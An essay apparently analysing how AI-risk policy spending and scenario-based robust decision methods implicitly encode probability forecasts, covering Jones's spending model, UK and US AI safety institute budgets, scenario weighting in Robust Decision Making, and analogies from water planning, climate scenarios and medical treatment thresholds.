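The main result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own starting point, which values a life at $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is a little more than a year's GDP per person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. Yet optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, so society would spend more to remove a third of the risk than removing all of it is worth.

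The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Each period in the model lasts ten years, so income covers ten years, but the value of a life is set at about 120 times one year's consumption. Putting both in the same units divides the value of a life by ten, which has the same effect in Jones's equation as dividing the risk by ten. The best budget for a 1% risk is then zero, and it stays zero until the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%. The 8.3% of GDP that Jones recommends for a 0.5% risk becomes the right amount for a 5% risk, and the 15.8% he recommends for a 1% risk becomes right for a 10% risk.

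After this correction, the case for spending is still strong, but only for people who think the risk is well above 1%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and anyone who shares that view should still favour an enormous budget. With the corrected units and Jones's other inputs, large and meaningful action does not make economic sense at a risk of 1%, although he told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that it does "even if the probability is 1%".

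The effectiveness of safety spending may be more doubtful than the size of the risk. Under Jones's assumptions, spending $31 billion, or 0.1% of US GDP, would remove less than a thousandth of the removable risk. A researcher who thinks that a few well-chosen projects could make AI much safer would find this estimate far too low, and could justify a budget of several billion dollars even if the risk were well below 1%. Evidence about what safety research achieves per dollar would therefore help set the budget as much as a better forecast would.

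*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to help or harm them. Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, support higher spending. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters, without appealing to the interests of people in the far future.

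### What asteroid defence shows about working backwards

In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly more in reducing the danger from AI, but doubts that governments will. She tests this by looking at how much they pay to avoid another possible cause of extinction, an asteroid strike. NASA looks for asteroids that might hit Earth, and in 2022 it knocked an asteroid off its path.

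Chevalier estimates that, without any defence, an asteroid has about a 2.4 in a million chance each year of killing all or a substantial part of the US population. She guesses that NASA's work has halved that chance, which lowers the risk by 12 in a million over ten years. For a population of 340 million, this saves about 4,000 lives on average, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. The United States therefore spent about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses as the value of a life ten years from now.

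This is the break-even formula with a different unknown. Chevalier holds the probability fixed and solves for the value of a life. An analyst could instead hold the value at $7.5 million and conclude that the government thinks the danger from asteroids is a tenth of what astronomers estimate. Her version is more believable because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has similar independent evidence about AI disasters, so someone who finds a low AI budget can't tell whether officials think the danger is small, doubt that money would help, or place little value on preventing it.

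Chevalier also gives reasons why a government might spend less than its own forecast would justify, even if it judged the danger correctly. Voters find it hard to judge very small probabilities. A country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone else as well, so each government has an incentive to let another pay. She expects this to be a bigger problem with AI because developing it is so profitable. People may also regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths.

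### What current budgets imply

Two of the best-known public bodies working on AI safety are the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In October 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to cut the institute's funding from £66 million to £60 million a year and keep it there until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). A year later, after AI models had been involved in several security incidents during testing, the government promised an additional £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The institute will have £100 million a year if the government spreads the extra money evenly over three years, or £180 million in a single year if it spends it all at once.

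Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in the 2026 financial year, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's current funding at $11 million and say that the White House has asked for $28 million for 2027. Even that is less than one ten-thousandth of the $310 billion a year, or 1% of US GDP, that Jones's model gives as the recommended minimum in most cases.

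The next table shows the break-even probability for each budget, assuming a disaster would cost each country roughly a third of a year's output (£1 trillion for the UK and $10 trillion for the United States). The three columns on the right give the probability if the body's work averts 10%, 1% or 0.1% of that loss.

| Budget | Cost per year | Averts 10% | Averts 1% | Averts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
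| AI Security Institute, 2025 plan | £60m | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |
| With the extra money over three years | £100m | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| With the extra money in one year | £180m | 0.18% | 1.8% | 18% |
| CAISI, 2026 | $10m | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| CAISI, 2027 request | $28m | 0.0028% | 0.028% | 0.28% |

Each row spans a hundredfold range, all of it due to the assumption about effectiveness. The rows for the two countries also differ by a factor of 60 before the new money. That doesn't mean British officials think a disaster is 60 times as likely as American officials do, because the British institute's tests also protect people in other countries, and CAISI is only one part of US government spending on AI risks.

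Supporters of these budgets also need to assume very little about the risk. If the disaster is extinction, the loss is $3,400 trillion (340 million American lives at $10 million each), and every percentage in the CAISI rows falls by a factor of 340. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 3% from the AI experts. The superforecasters' figure is about 0.005% a year. At that probability, a typical superforecaster should support CAISI's larger budget if it removes one six-thousandth of the risk. Current budgets are so small that both worried and relaxed forecasters can support them, so we can infer almost nothing from them about what officials expect.

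A refusal to spend more may be more revealing, because it sets an upper limit on the implied risk. Suppose Congress rejects the extra $17 million for CAISI even though it believes the money would remove a thousandth of the extinction risk. On these values, Congress must think the risk is below 0.0005% a year, a tenth of the superforecasters' figure. This inference works only if Congress actually weighs the money against the risk, and there is good evidence that budgets come about in other ways.

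One of them is habit. The institute's £60 million reflects activity "to maintain current operations", according to a footnote in the UK's 2025 plan, so the figure came from last year's staff and projects. Another is bargaining. The White House asked Congress for $854 million for NIST as a whole in 2027, while the House of Representatives proposed about $1.3 billion. Much of the gap concerned a manufacturing programme and local projects unrelated to AI, but CAISI's money is part of the same negotiation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft of the spending bill, dated 12 November, was still awaiting markup six weeks into the financial year.

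After the summer's incidents, an official could have asked for more money because she had reasonably raised her estimate of the danger, or because she expected ministers to want something to announce. The additional £120 million is consistent with either reason.

Budgets often serve several purposes, so it is wrong to count their whole cost as safety spending. Gates and Szakal say that the bigger CAISI budget would also speed up the adoption of American AI abroad and help the United States stay ahead of competitors. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also presents the UK's new package as a way to help British AI companies grow and keep the country safe. If half of CAISI's $28 million goes to promoting American industry, every percentage in the last row should be half as large.

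### Why "worth doing anyway" does not set a budget

Supporters of no-regret measures can use these other purposes to argue that they don't need a forecast at all. If a measure has ordinary benefits worth B a year, the condition becomes

p > (C − B)/(rL)

When B is larger than C, the measure pays for itself even if the probability of an AI disaster is zero.

If a programme's ordinary benefits exceed its cost, that is a good reason to start it without a forecast of AI risk, but it says little about when to stop expanding it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first $1 billion spent on cyber defence prevents $1.2 billion of ordinary crime. The government should spend it even if it expects no AI disaster. A second $1 billion prevents only $0.3 billion of crime, because the first has already fixed the worst weaknesses, but it would also reduce the damage from a $10 trillion AI disaster by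 another 0.5%, or $50 billion. The remaining $0.7 billion of benefit has to come from reducing that damage, so the second billion is worth spending only if the disaster has at least a 1.4% chance each year. Two ministers who agree about the first billion can therefore disagree about the second because their forecasts of AI disaster differ.

Even the first billion spent on the cyber programme has an opportunity cost, which is what the same money and staff would have achieved elsewhere. If hospitals could have used them to prevent $1.5 billion of harm, the programme leaves the country $0.3 billion worse off before counting AI. If that billion would also avert 1% of the $10 trillion loss, spending it on the programme is better only when the disaster has more than a 0.3% chance each year. In the earlier invented example, Build looks like a typical no-regret package, but it does worse than Watch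 if AI takes a long time to arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their 2024 essay that if the risk of catastrophe were even 1%, governments would have to increase spending on it by orders of magnitude and consider stopping AI development. They give this as a reason not to rely on estimates of the risk, and prefer policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

But the same reasoning applies to a government that takes Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. If a 1% risk would justify a hundredfold increase in spending, a government that makes no such increase is acting as if the risk is much lower than 1%, or as if the extra money would achieve little. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the government isn't acting on any probability, and that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a number it can't justify to them. That is a strong reply when the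 policy is a ban on publishing AI models, since the government can decline to impose one. It is weaker for budgets, because the government has to choose an amount, even if it chooses zero. A reader commenting on the essay asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. A cyber programme sized for a negligible risk could pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test and still be far too small if the risk is high.

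In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience "requires significant investment" and complain that governments have neglected it. They want security testing with AI tools for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software vulnerabilities, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. They argue that these measures would be far less burdensome than trying to stop powerful AI from spreading, which might be true. But that comparison doesn't establish how much to spend on them, and the essay gives no amount.

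Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the UK's October package includes £100 million for the laboratory, £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £130 million for two new cyber-defence projects. Most of this could qualify as no-regret spending, since natural diseases and ordinary hackers would remain a problem without AI. But a minister who thought AI was much more likely to help someone make a virus than attack a power grid would have divided the money differently, and one who thought both were very likely would have asked for more.

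Some spending decisions depend less on the forecast. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who wants an AI company to use more of its computing power for safety research. The computing power has to come from either the company's customers or its work on more capable models. Gan caps customers' loss of services at 11.5% of what they would otherwise get during a period of rapid AI progress. If the probability of catastrophe without the extra safety work is 75%, taking computing power from customers early on lowers it to 51%. The same policy lowers a 25% probability to 14%. Gan presents these figures as scenarios, not estimates. The condition that determines which source involves the smaller sacrifice is the same in both, so two regulators who disagree widely about the risk could agree on where the computing power should come from.

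They would still have to agree on the 11.5%, and Gan finds that who should bear the loss depends on that figure. With a larger limit, customers lose increasingly valuable services, and at some point slowing capabilities work becomes the smaller loss. A regulator who thinks catastrophe very likely has a reason to set a larger limit, so her forecast can affect even who bears the loss.

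## How choosing and counting scenarios assigns weight

A scenario's probability weight is its share of influence on the decision, whether or not anyone states it. Analysts who test policies against scenarios affect these weights when they choose the scenarios and when they turn the results into a recommendation. Both steps leave evidence from which an outsider can infer the weights, whereas a budget gives only one number.

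### Leaving a scenario out

In the invented example, minimax regret favours Build. Suppose the official who draws up the table finds the long case far-fetched and deletes it. Emergency's largest regret then falls from 38 to 5 while Build's stays at 30, so the same rule now recommends emergency laws.

Maximin's recommendation can change too. If she deletes the short case instead, Build's worst loss drops from 60 to 20 while Emergency's stays at 40, so maximin switches from Emergency to Build. Deleting the medium case changes neither rule's recommendation. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues explain why some deletions matter and others don't by sorting eleven measures of robustness according to the scenarios they use. Maximin and minimax regret use only one scenario for each option, the one where it does worst, so deleting a scenario that isn't the worst for any option leaves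 their recommendations unchanged.

An official who assigns probabilities to the cases can work out when deleting the long case matters. Suppose she considers the short and medium cases equally likely. Emergency then has a lower expected loss than Build whenever the long case has a probability below 28%. If she puts the long case at 10%, she would choose Emergency with or without it, but if she puts it at 40%, the shorter table would lead her to choose the wrong policy.

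Keeping an unlikely scenario can also mislead her. With the long case on the list, minimax regret favours Build whether the chance of that case is 40% or one in a million. The recommended policy changes when she decides that the long case is worth listing, and she has to decide that before she can apply the rule.

### What "plausible" commits an analyst to

Robust Decision Making covers only plausible futures, since no list can include every logically possible one. An analyst who leaves out superhuman AI arriving next week does so because she thinks it too unlikely. She is therefore applying a minimum likelihood, even if she couldn't say whether it is 1% or 0.001%. Two analysts who agree about all the evidence can list different futures because their minimums differ.

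She might answer that by "plausible" she means coherent, so a future belongs on the list if someone can explain, from known causes, how it would come about. Many scenario writers may think this way. But people can tell coherent stories about almost any arrival date, so she would still need some way to choose among them. She might also include a scenario because it is instructive, as when a hospital rehearses for a plane crash that its managers don't expect. Even so, the managers must think that the chance of a crash, multiplied by the harm, justifies an afternoon's rehearsal, which is the break-even calculation again.

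*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), a philosophical study of Robust Decision Making, describes how analysts choose scenarios in practice. In 2000 David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for energy-saving technology. They used data and theory to confine each uncertain input to a plausible range. For example, they limited the number for how strongly economic growth responds to energy costs to between 0 and 0.1. There were still far too many combinations to test, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 to represent the rest. The last step of Robust Decision Making is to search the full set of combinations for cases that would overturn the recommendation. This guards against an unlucky choice of 1,611, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the growth figure is 0.2, because the full set only includes values up to 0.1.

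Widening or narrowing a range can reverse a recommendation. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2012 airport-planning experiment by Jan Kwakkel and two colleagues. A fixed plan beat one that could adapt to changing demand when the experimenters used a narrow range of future demand for flights, but the adaptive plan won when they used a wide range. In a 2019 comparison of four ways for competing businesses to make decisions, different approaches likewise won in narrow and wide sets of futures. The airport result is especially relevant to AI policy because supporters of forecast-free policies often recommend adaptable plans. A government gains from adaptability only if the future might vary a lot, so somebody confident about timelines may reasonably prefer a fixed plan.

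### Counting the scenarios a policy passes

Robust satisficing uses more of the list than maximin does, because every scenario affects the result. With a short list, the natural way to apply it is to count the scenarios in which each option is good enough. Suppose the government in the example treats a regret of 10 or less as good enough, though that threshold is open to dispute. Build then meets the threshold in the medium and long scenarios, Emergency in the short and medium ones, and Watch only in the long one.

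Build and Emergency are tied. An adviser points out that a short timeline could mean a breakthrough at an American company or at a Chinese one, and splits the short case in two. If both new cases have the same losses as the old one, Emergency now leads. A colleague instead splits the long case into one future where progress is slow throughout and another where it stalls and then recovers, and Build leads.

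| Scenarios on the list | Watch passes | Build passes | Emergency passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, medium, long | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Short case split in two | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Long case split in two | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Neither adviser has learned anything about AI. Both policies pass in the medium case, so the choice between them depends on the other two. A minister who wants the best chance of an acceptable result should choose Emergency if she thinks the short case more likely than the long one, and Build if she thinks the reverse. This is the dispute over timelines that the exercise was meant to avoid. By counting, the government settles it by how many short and long cases are in the table.

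Merging scenarios in which every option has the same losses would undo both splits here, and it is a sensible habit. But real scenarios are rarely exact copies. Under every policy, the government might lose a few points more from a Chinese breakthrough than from an American one, and there is no rule for how different two scenarios must be to count separately.

Worst-case rules don't have this problem. Splitting a scenario never changes the maximin or minimax regret choice in a table like this one, because a second copy of a column cannot change the largest number in a row. Leaving out a scenario can still change the choice. Some rules lie between the two kinds, such as a measure in *Robustness Metrics* that takes the regret at the 90th percentile so that a few freak scenarios can't determine the choice. But an analyst who adds enough harmless scenarios can push a dangerous one into the tenth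 that this measure leaves out.

### Why even sampling is also a forecast

Analysts with a computer model can test thousands of futures instead of three, but the program has to draw them from some probability distribution. Analysts usually draw evenly from the range of each uncertain input. This assigns a uniform distribution to each input, even though it looks like a way to avoid favouring any future.

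Suppose an analyst believes only that very capable AI will take between 1 and 50 years to arrive. She simulates futures by drawing the number of years evenly from that range, and AI arrives within five years in about 8% of them. Her colleague has the same belief but draws the speed of progress evenly instead. He measures speed as the share of the work remaining today that researchers finish each year, from a fiftieth to all of it. In his futures, AI arrives within five years about 82% of the time. A policy that works only if AI takes longer than five years will therefore succeed in about 92% of her futures and 18% of his. Running more simulations would make each figure more precise but would not close the gap between them.

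Even sampling is defensible when the analyst only wants to find the futures in which a policy fails, as in the original form of Robust Decision Making. She needs some samples in every region, but it hardly matters how many. The Boston reservoir planners, for instance, did not need to assume that all climates were equally likely. But anyone who recommends a policy because it succeeds in 80% of futures is relying on a hidden forecast.

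### Starr, Rosenhead and equal weights

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing relies on the kind of probabilities that its supporters say nobody has under deep uncertainty. They start with the domain criterion, which Lempert has presented as the rule's inspiration. Martin Starr proposed this criterion in the 1960s for people who know nothing about which scenario will happen. Such a person considers every possible set of probabilities for the scenarios, gives each set equal weight, and chooses the option that is best under the largest share of these sets.

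In the invented example with only the short and long cases, Emergency is best whenever the short case has a probability above 52%. That is 48% of the possible forecasts, the largest share of any option, so the domain criterion selects it. With three cases, these shares are areas on the map of three probabilities. The next table shows the share of forecasts for which each option is best.

| Scenarios on the list | Watch | Build | Emergency |
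|---|---|---|---|
| Short and long | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| Short, medium, long | 3% | 56% | 41% |
| Short case split in two | under 1% | 31% | 69% |
| Long case split in two | 8% | 72% | 20% |

Starr preferred his criterion to Laplace's older rule, which gives every scenario the same probability and chooses the option with the highest expected value. He thought any rule that relies on one set of probabilities is too sensitive to the choice of set. His own rule uses every set, but each listed scenario still adds a dimension to the space of forecasts. Listing two versions of the short case therefore makes most forecasts lean towards short timelines, which changes the winner from Build to Emergency.

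The second ancestor is a 1972 paper by Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta on planning in stages. A planner's first decision closes off some long-run plans and keeps others open. Rosenhead and his colleagues defined the robustness of that decision as the number of acceptable long-run outcomes it keeps open, divided by the number available at the start. They noted that a planner who maximises this ratio is following Laplace's rule, with an acceptable outcome worth 1 and any other outcome worth 0.

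The government in the example did the same thing when it counted passes. Build's pass rate of two out of three is its expected score if a pass is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and each case has a probability of one third. When the adviser split the short case, she raised its probability to one half. McPhail and colleagues say that measures that add up or average results across scenarios effectively weight every scenario equally. They also note that the domain criterion has changed meaning in engineering, where it refers to the share of possible futures in which a policy meets a fixed standard. Analysts often estimate this from the share of sampled scenarios that pass. This description no longer mentions Starr's probabilities, but counting passes still weights the scenarios equally.

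### Why the case for robustness needs a count

The modern rule's origins alone don't show that it needs equal weights, so Mogensen and Thorstad look at why anyone finds robustness attractive. An official might choose whatever policy is best on her single best guess, as the philosopher John Broome has recommended for climate policy. That policy may be disastrous on other forecasts that her evidence also allows. This objection to relying on a best guess is persuasive, but it applies to other rules too.

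Mogensen and Thorstad use a common metaphor in which each forecast the evidence allows is a member of a committee. An official in the example might only be able to narrow the probability of the short case to between 10% and 60%. If she may choose any option that at least one committee member thinks best, she may choose Watch, Build or Emergency, because each is best somewhere in that range. If she may choose only an option that every member thinks best, she can't choose anything. If she follows the rule proposed by Gilboa and Schmeidler and compares options by their lowest expected value, only the most pessimistic members affect her choice.

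In each case, it seems wrong that one or two members overrule the many who disagree. The official wants to say that Build is best for most of the committee. But there are infinitely many probabilities between 10% and 60%, so she cannot count members and needs to measure how large one part of the committee is compared with another. If she measures by width, Build is best on 77% of the range, Emergency on 17% and Watch on 6%. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that a measure of this kind is itself the probability that a given forecast is right.

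### Savage's objection and a reply

Leonard Savage had already explained why probabilities about probabilities cause trouble. Suppose the official gives the forecasts p₁, p₂ and so on weights q₁, q₂ and so on, where each weight is her probability that the forecast is the correct one. Her own probability for the short case then has to be their weighted average:

p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

If she spreads her weights evenly between 10% and 60%, the average is 35%. She then has the single forecast she set out to avoid, and could use it to calculate which option has the lowest expected loss. She would also be claiming a precise probability for every forecast of the short case while saying her evidence is too thin to support one for the short case itself. Mogensen and Thorstad think there is a strong case that this is incoherent.

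The averaging step assumes that a rational person defers to the forecast her evidence supports. If she learned that the correct forecast was 40%, she would adopt 40%. Mogensen and Thorstad find this principle very plausible, though they acknowledge it has critics.

They then reply on behalf of robust satisficing that weights count as probabilities only if they apply to a sample space, meaning a set of possibilities of which exactly one is real. The faces of a die form a sample space because the die lands on exactly one of them, but a set of forecasts need not form one. James Joyce and other philosophers hold that when evidence is incomplete, even an ideal reasoner should have an imprecise opinion, such as "between 10% and 60%". On that view, the whole range is the correct response to the official's evidence, and it contains no single correct forecast for her to identify. She can then say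 that Build is best on most of the range without implying that anything is likely, just as she might say that most of a county is woodland.

Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how many readers this will persuade. Measuring the range may appeal to people because they tacitly treat its members as rival candidates for the truth. People who write about deep uncertainty also often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct forecast nobody has found. Writers who describe the probabilities this way are treating the range as a sample space, so they cannot use the reply.

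The reply is even weaker when analysts count scenarios rather than forecasts, as they more often do in Robust Decision Making. Exactly one of the listed scenarios is supposed to come true, so the list is a sample space on any philosophical view, and equal weights on its members behave just like probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad say that the charge of "smuggling in probabilities via the back door" is harder to evade here. Published AI exercises tend to use a handful of described futures and rarely ranges of probabilities, so the reply is weaker for them too.

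Supporters could still say that nobody has to follow the count. Lempert and his colleagues have written that their method leaves others to determine the best strategy, and only reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to consider. A minister could see from the table that Emergency fails in the long case and Build fails in the short one, then make her own choice without weighting the cases equally. She would still need some other reason for her choice, and if that reason is a view about timelines, she could state it.

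### Duplicate options and duplicate scenarios

An analyst can split options as well as scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the domain criterion to an election in which each forecast votes for its best option. Similar options can split the vote. In the example with three cases, Build is best on 56% of forecasts and Emergency on 41%. If the government lists two slightly different versions of Build, each might be best on about 28%, and Emergency would win without having improved.

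Robust satisficing works more like approval voting, in which voters support every candidate they find acceptable. If one version of Build is acceptable under a forecast, the other usually would be too, so the extra option does little harm. Mogensen and Thorstad count this as a strong reason to prefer robust satisficing to the domain criterion, because officials can divide almost any policy into as many variants as they like.

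The protection depends on a fixed standard of what is acceptable. Researchers in this tradition usually define a good result as one with small regret, and regret depends on which options are available. If parliament rules out emergency laws, for example, Build passes in all three cases instead of two. Lempert, Popper and Bankes defend regret because leaders want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it and every option therefore had zero regret.

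Their comparison with voting treats the options as candidates and the forecasts as voters. Approval voting deals with duplicate candidates but not duplicate voters. When the adviser split the short case, she counted one forecast twice, like giving one voter a second ballot, and a fixed standard would not have prevented this.

### Tests in water planning

Water engineers have tested how much these choices affect analyses. In a 2020 study, McPhail and colleagues used a standard invented problem in which a town earns money from activities that pollute a lake. The town decides how much pollution to release each year for a century, and the lake may not recover if the pollution passes a threshold. Five inputs are uncertain, including how much pollution arrives naturally, how quickly the lake clears it, and how heavily the town discounts future income.

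McPhail and colleagues generated 18,000 scenarios and grouped them into 300 sets of 20 to 100. They spread some sets evenly over the possible values of the five inputs. They clustered others around four very different futures, as climate researchers often do, and arranged the rest along a line from worst conditions to best. They then scored 4,611 pollution plans against every scenario for peak pollution, economic benefit and how often the lake stayed below the threshold. They calculated each plan's robustness with eleven measures, including maximin, minimax regret, Laplace's rule and the share of scenarios passed.

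The choice of scenarios greatly affected how robust a plan appeared. Scores often differed by more than 10% between one kind of set and another, and scores from the clustered sets differed most from those of the other two kinds. The number of scenarios in a set mattered much less than where they fell in the range of possible futures. For most measures, though, the ranking of the plans barely changed. The main exceptions were three measures based on the spread or shape of the results, and a best-case measure that gave nearly every plan a perfect score, so that tiny changes reordered them.

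This is the best evidence that equal weights can be harmless, and it counts somewhat against the invented example, where a single split reverses the advice. But McPhail and colleagues compared rankings across thousands of plans. Such a ranking can stay nearly the same when the top two plans change places, even though that swap changes which plan a government adopts. They also drew every scenario from the same fixed ranges, taken from earlier studies, so they tested how to distribute scenarios within agreed limits but not where the limits should be. They warn that their results probably depend on the lake problem and that nobody knows yet how the effect would carry over to real decisions.

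Their earlier work suggests that if one option does better than another in every scenario, all the measures agree about which is better, and that disagreement grows as the options swap places from one scenario to the next. Build and Emergency swap places between the short and long cases. The options in most serious disputes about AI policy probably do too, since people rarely argue at length over a policy that is worse in every future.

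Studies of actual rivers have found larger effects. According to a 2020 report in Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, Quinn and colleagues examined the "scenario-neutral" method that many water planners use to find out which uncertain factors matter most. The planners vary each factor independently and treat no combination as more likely than another. Quinn and colleagues questioned whether this is neutral, because planners still have to assume a range for each factor and assume that the factors are unrelated. They modelled how drought would affect hundreds of holders of water rights in the Upper Colorado River Basin under four scenario designs, some based on climate projections, some on reconstructions of the distant past, and some on conditions around those of the last century. The choice of design could starkly change both how shortages were distributed among users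 and which factors were worth monitoring. Since nobody can know which scenarios are most plausible, the researchers recommend that planners use several competing designs.

The assumption that factors are unrelated would also matter in AI policy. An analyst might vary the speed of AI progress and the strictness of regulation independently. But fast progress could cause accidents, and accidents could lead to strict laws. Futures with fast progress and no laws would then be rarer than in her sample.

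Planners in Tanzania's Rufiji River basin face a similar problem. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* reports that reservoir designs chosen for their robustness under one group of climate scenarios differ in important ways from those chosen under another. The differences matter most if the people involved trust some scenarios more than others. Reis and Shortridge (2020) also examine the shape of the distribution for each input in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*.

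Water planners have records of rainfall and river flow to help them set their ranges, but scenario writers in AI policy have no comparable records. There is no reason to expect the scenario writers' choices to matter less.

### The argument over emission scenarios

Climate researchers argued over the same question after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published forty scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 without assigning them probabilities. The following year, Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, argued in *Nature* that policymakers need to know how likely severe warming is. If experts don't tell them, he wrote, users will invent their own probabilities, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely.

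Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that emissions depend on people's choices, so nobody can estimate their probability as a scientist estimates the frequency of a natural event. They argued that numbers based on expert opinion would hide the uncertainty behind false precision.

The panel's own scenarios show that Schneider's worry about equal weights was practical. They followed four storylines about the world's development, and the panel highlighted six scenarios to illustrate them. Three of the six came from a single storyline of rapid economic growth, which the panel had divided by energy source. Treating the six scenarios as equally likely gives rapid growth a probability of one half, while treating the four storylines as equally likely gives it one quarter.

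Grübler and Nakicenovic still had a point that applies to AI. A minister deciding whether to restrict a technology can't take a forecast of its progress as given, because the forecast depends partly on her decision. The AI Futures Project deals with this by giving dates that assume nobody slows AI down. Forecasters can make conditional estimates like that without claiming to predict politics, so the objection mainly limits which probabilities experts should state, rather than ruling out all of them.

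### What two AI scenario sets leave out

The Centre for Future Generations tested its policies for Europe against five futures. A reader who adds up a policy's scores across the five gives each future a weight of 20%, including the one in which progress levels off and the one in which AI systems automate their own development. Few forecasters would agree with those weights. More than half of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought human-level AI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and many of them might put the chance of a levelling-off well above 20%. The AI Futures Project would give far more than 20% to automated AI development.

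The set also has no separate scenario in which AI keeps improving and spreads through the economy over decades, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Adding one might weaken the case for urgent measures. Splitting the race between the United States and China into two scenarios, one that ends in war and one that doesn't, would probably strengthen the case for defence. The centre's staff could reasonably say that they chose futures that would expose different weaknesses. That is a good reason to use the list, but it doesn't justify adding up the scores.

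In Jackson's four futures, the assumption that AI always brings sizable benefits has more effect than the number of futures. Any policy that slows AI down therefore loses large benefits in every column, however the four are weighted. In the invented example, Emergency's loss of 40 in the long case is mostly benefits the country gives up. If an analyst thought the technology would be much less useful and put that loss at 15, Emergency's largest regret would be 13, and minimax regret would favour it over Build.

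The invented example also leaves out a possibility, since very capable AI arrives in all three of its cases. A careful official might add a fourth case in which it never arrives, with the same losses as the long case. This would not be an artificial split, because "late" and "never" are different predictions. With a regret of 10 still as the pass mark, Build would pass in three cases and Emergency in two. The "never" case would have a quarter of the weight, though fewer than one in twenty of the researchers in the Cybernews survey expect it.

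## What a threshold implies about likelihood and speed

The threshold in that count, a regret of 10, was arbitrary, and a different one would have changed the result. If the government accepts any regret up to 30, Build is the only option that passes in all three cases (short, medium and long), because Emergency's regret in the long case is 38. If it instead accepts any loss up to 50, only Emergency passes in all three, because Build's loss in the short case is 60.

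| Largest regret allowed | Options that pass in every case | Largest loss allowed | Options that pass in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | None | Under 40 | None |
| 30 to 37 | Build | 40 to 59 | Emergency |
| 38 to 69 | Build, Emergency | 60 to 99 | Build, Emergency |
| 70 or more | All three | 100 or more | All three |

An official who sees the options' scores before she sets the bar can set it to get either policy. She might have a reason for the bar that is independent of the table. Perhaps a loss above 50 would bankrupt the state, so 49 and 51 really are very different. Even then, she is taking a position on likelihood if she insists that the policy pass in every case. Suppose the short case has a one in a thousand chance, and ignore the medium case. Emergency does 32 points worse than Build in the long case, which is almost certain. To prefer Emergency on average, she has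 to think that Build's extra harm in the short case is about 32,000 points, rather than the 30 in the table. If the short case has a one in ten chance, the extra harm need only be 288 points. To defend the bar, she needs either a high probability or an enormous loss.

### Doctors and the treatment threshold

Most thresholds in AI policy are triggers, which tell a developer or a government to respond once a test or measurement reaches some level. Doctors use triggers too. In the 1970s, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without being certain that the patient has it. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, c the cost of treating a healthy patient, and b the net benefit of treating a sick one. Treatment gains pb on average and wastes (1 − p)c, so it is worthwhile when

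p > c/(c + b)

In this invented example, a developer is deciding whether to add protections to a new model. The protections waste $50 million if the model is harmless and prevent an average of $1 billion in harm, net of their cost, if it is dangerous. The ratio c/b is 1/20, so the developer should add them when the chance of danger is above 1/21, or 4.8%.

Developers usually have test results to go on. The weight of a result depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how likely it would be if the model were dangerous, divided by how likely it would be if the model were safe. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A result should therefore trigger the response when

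likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (c/b)

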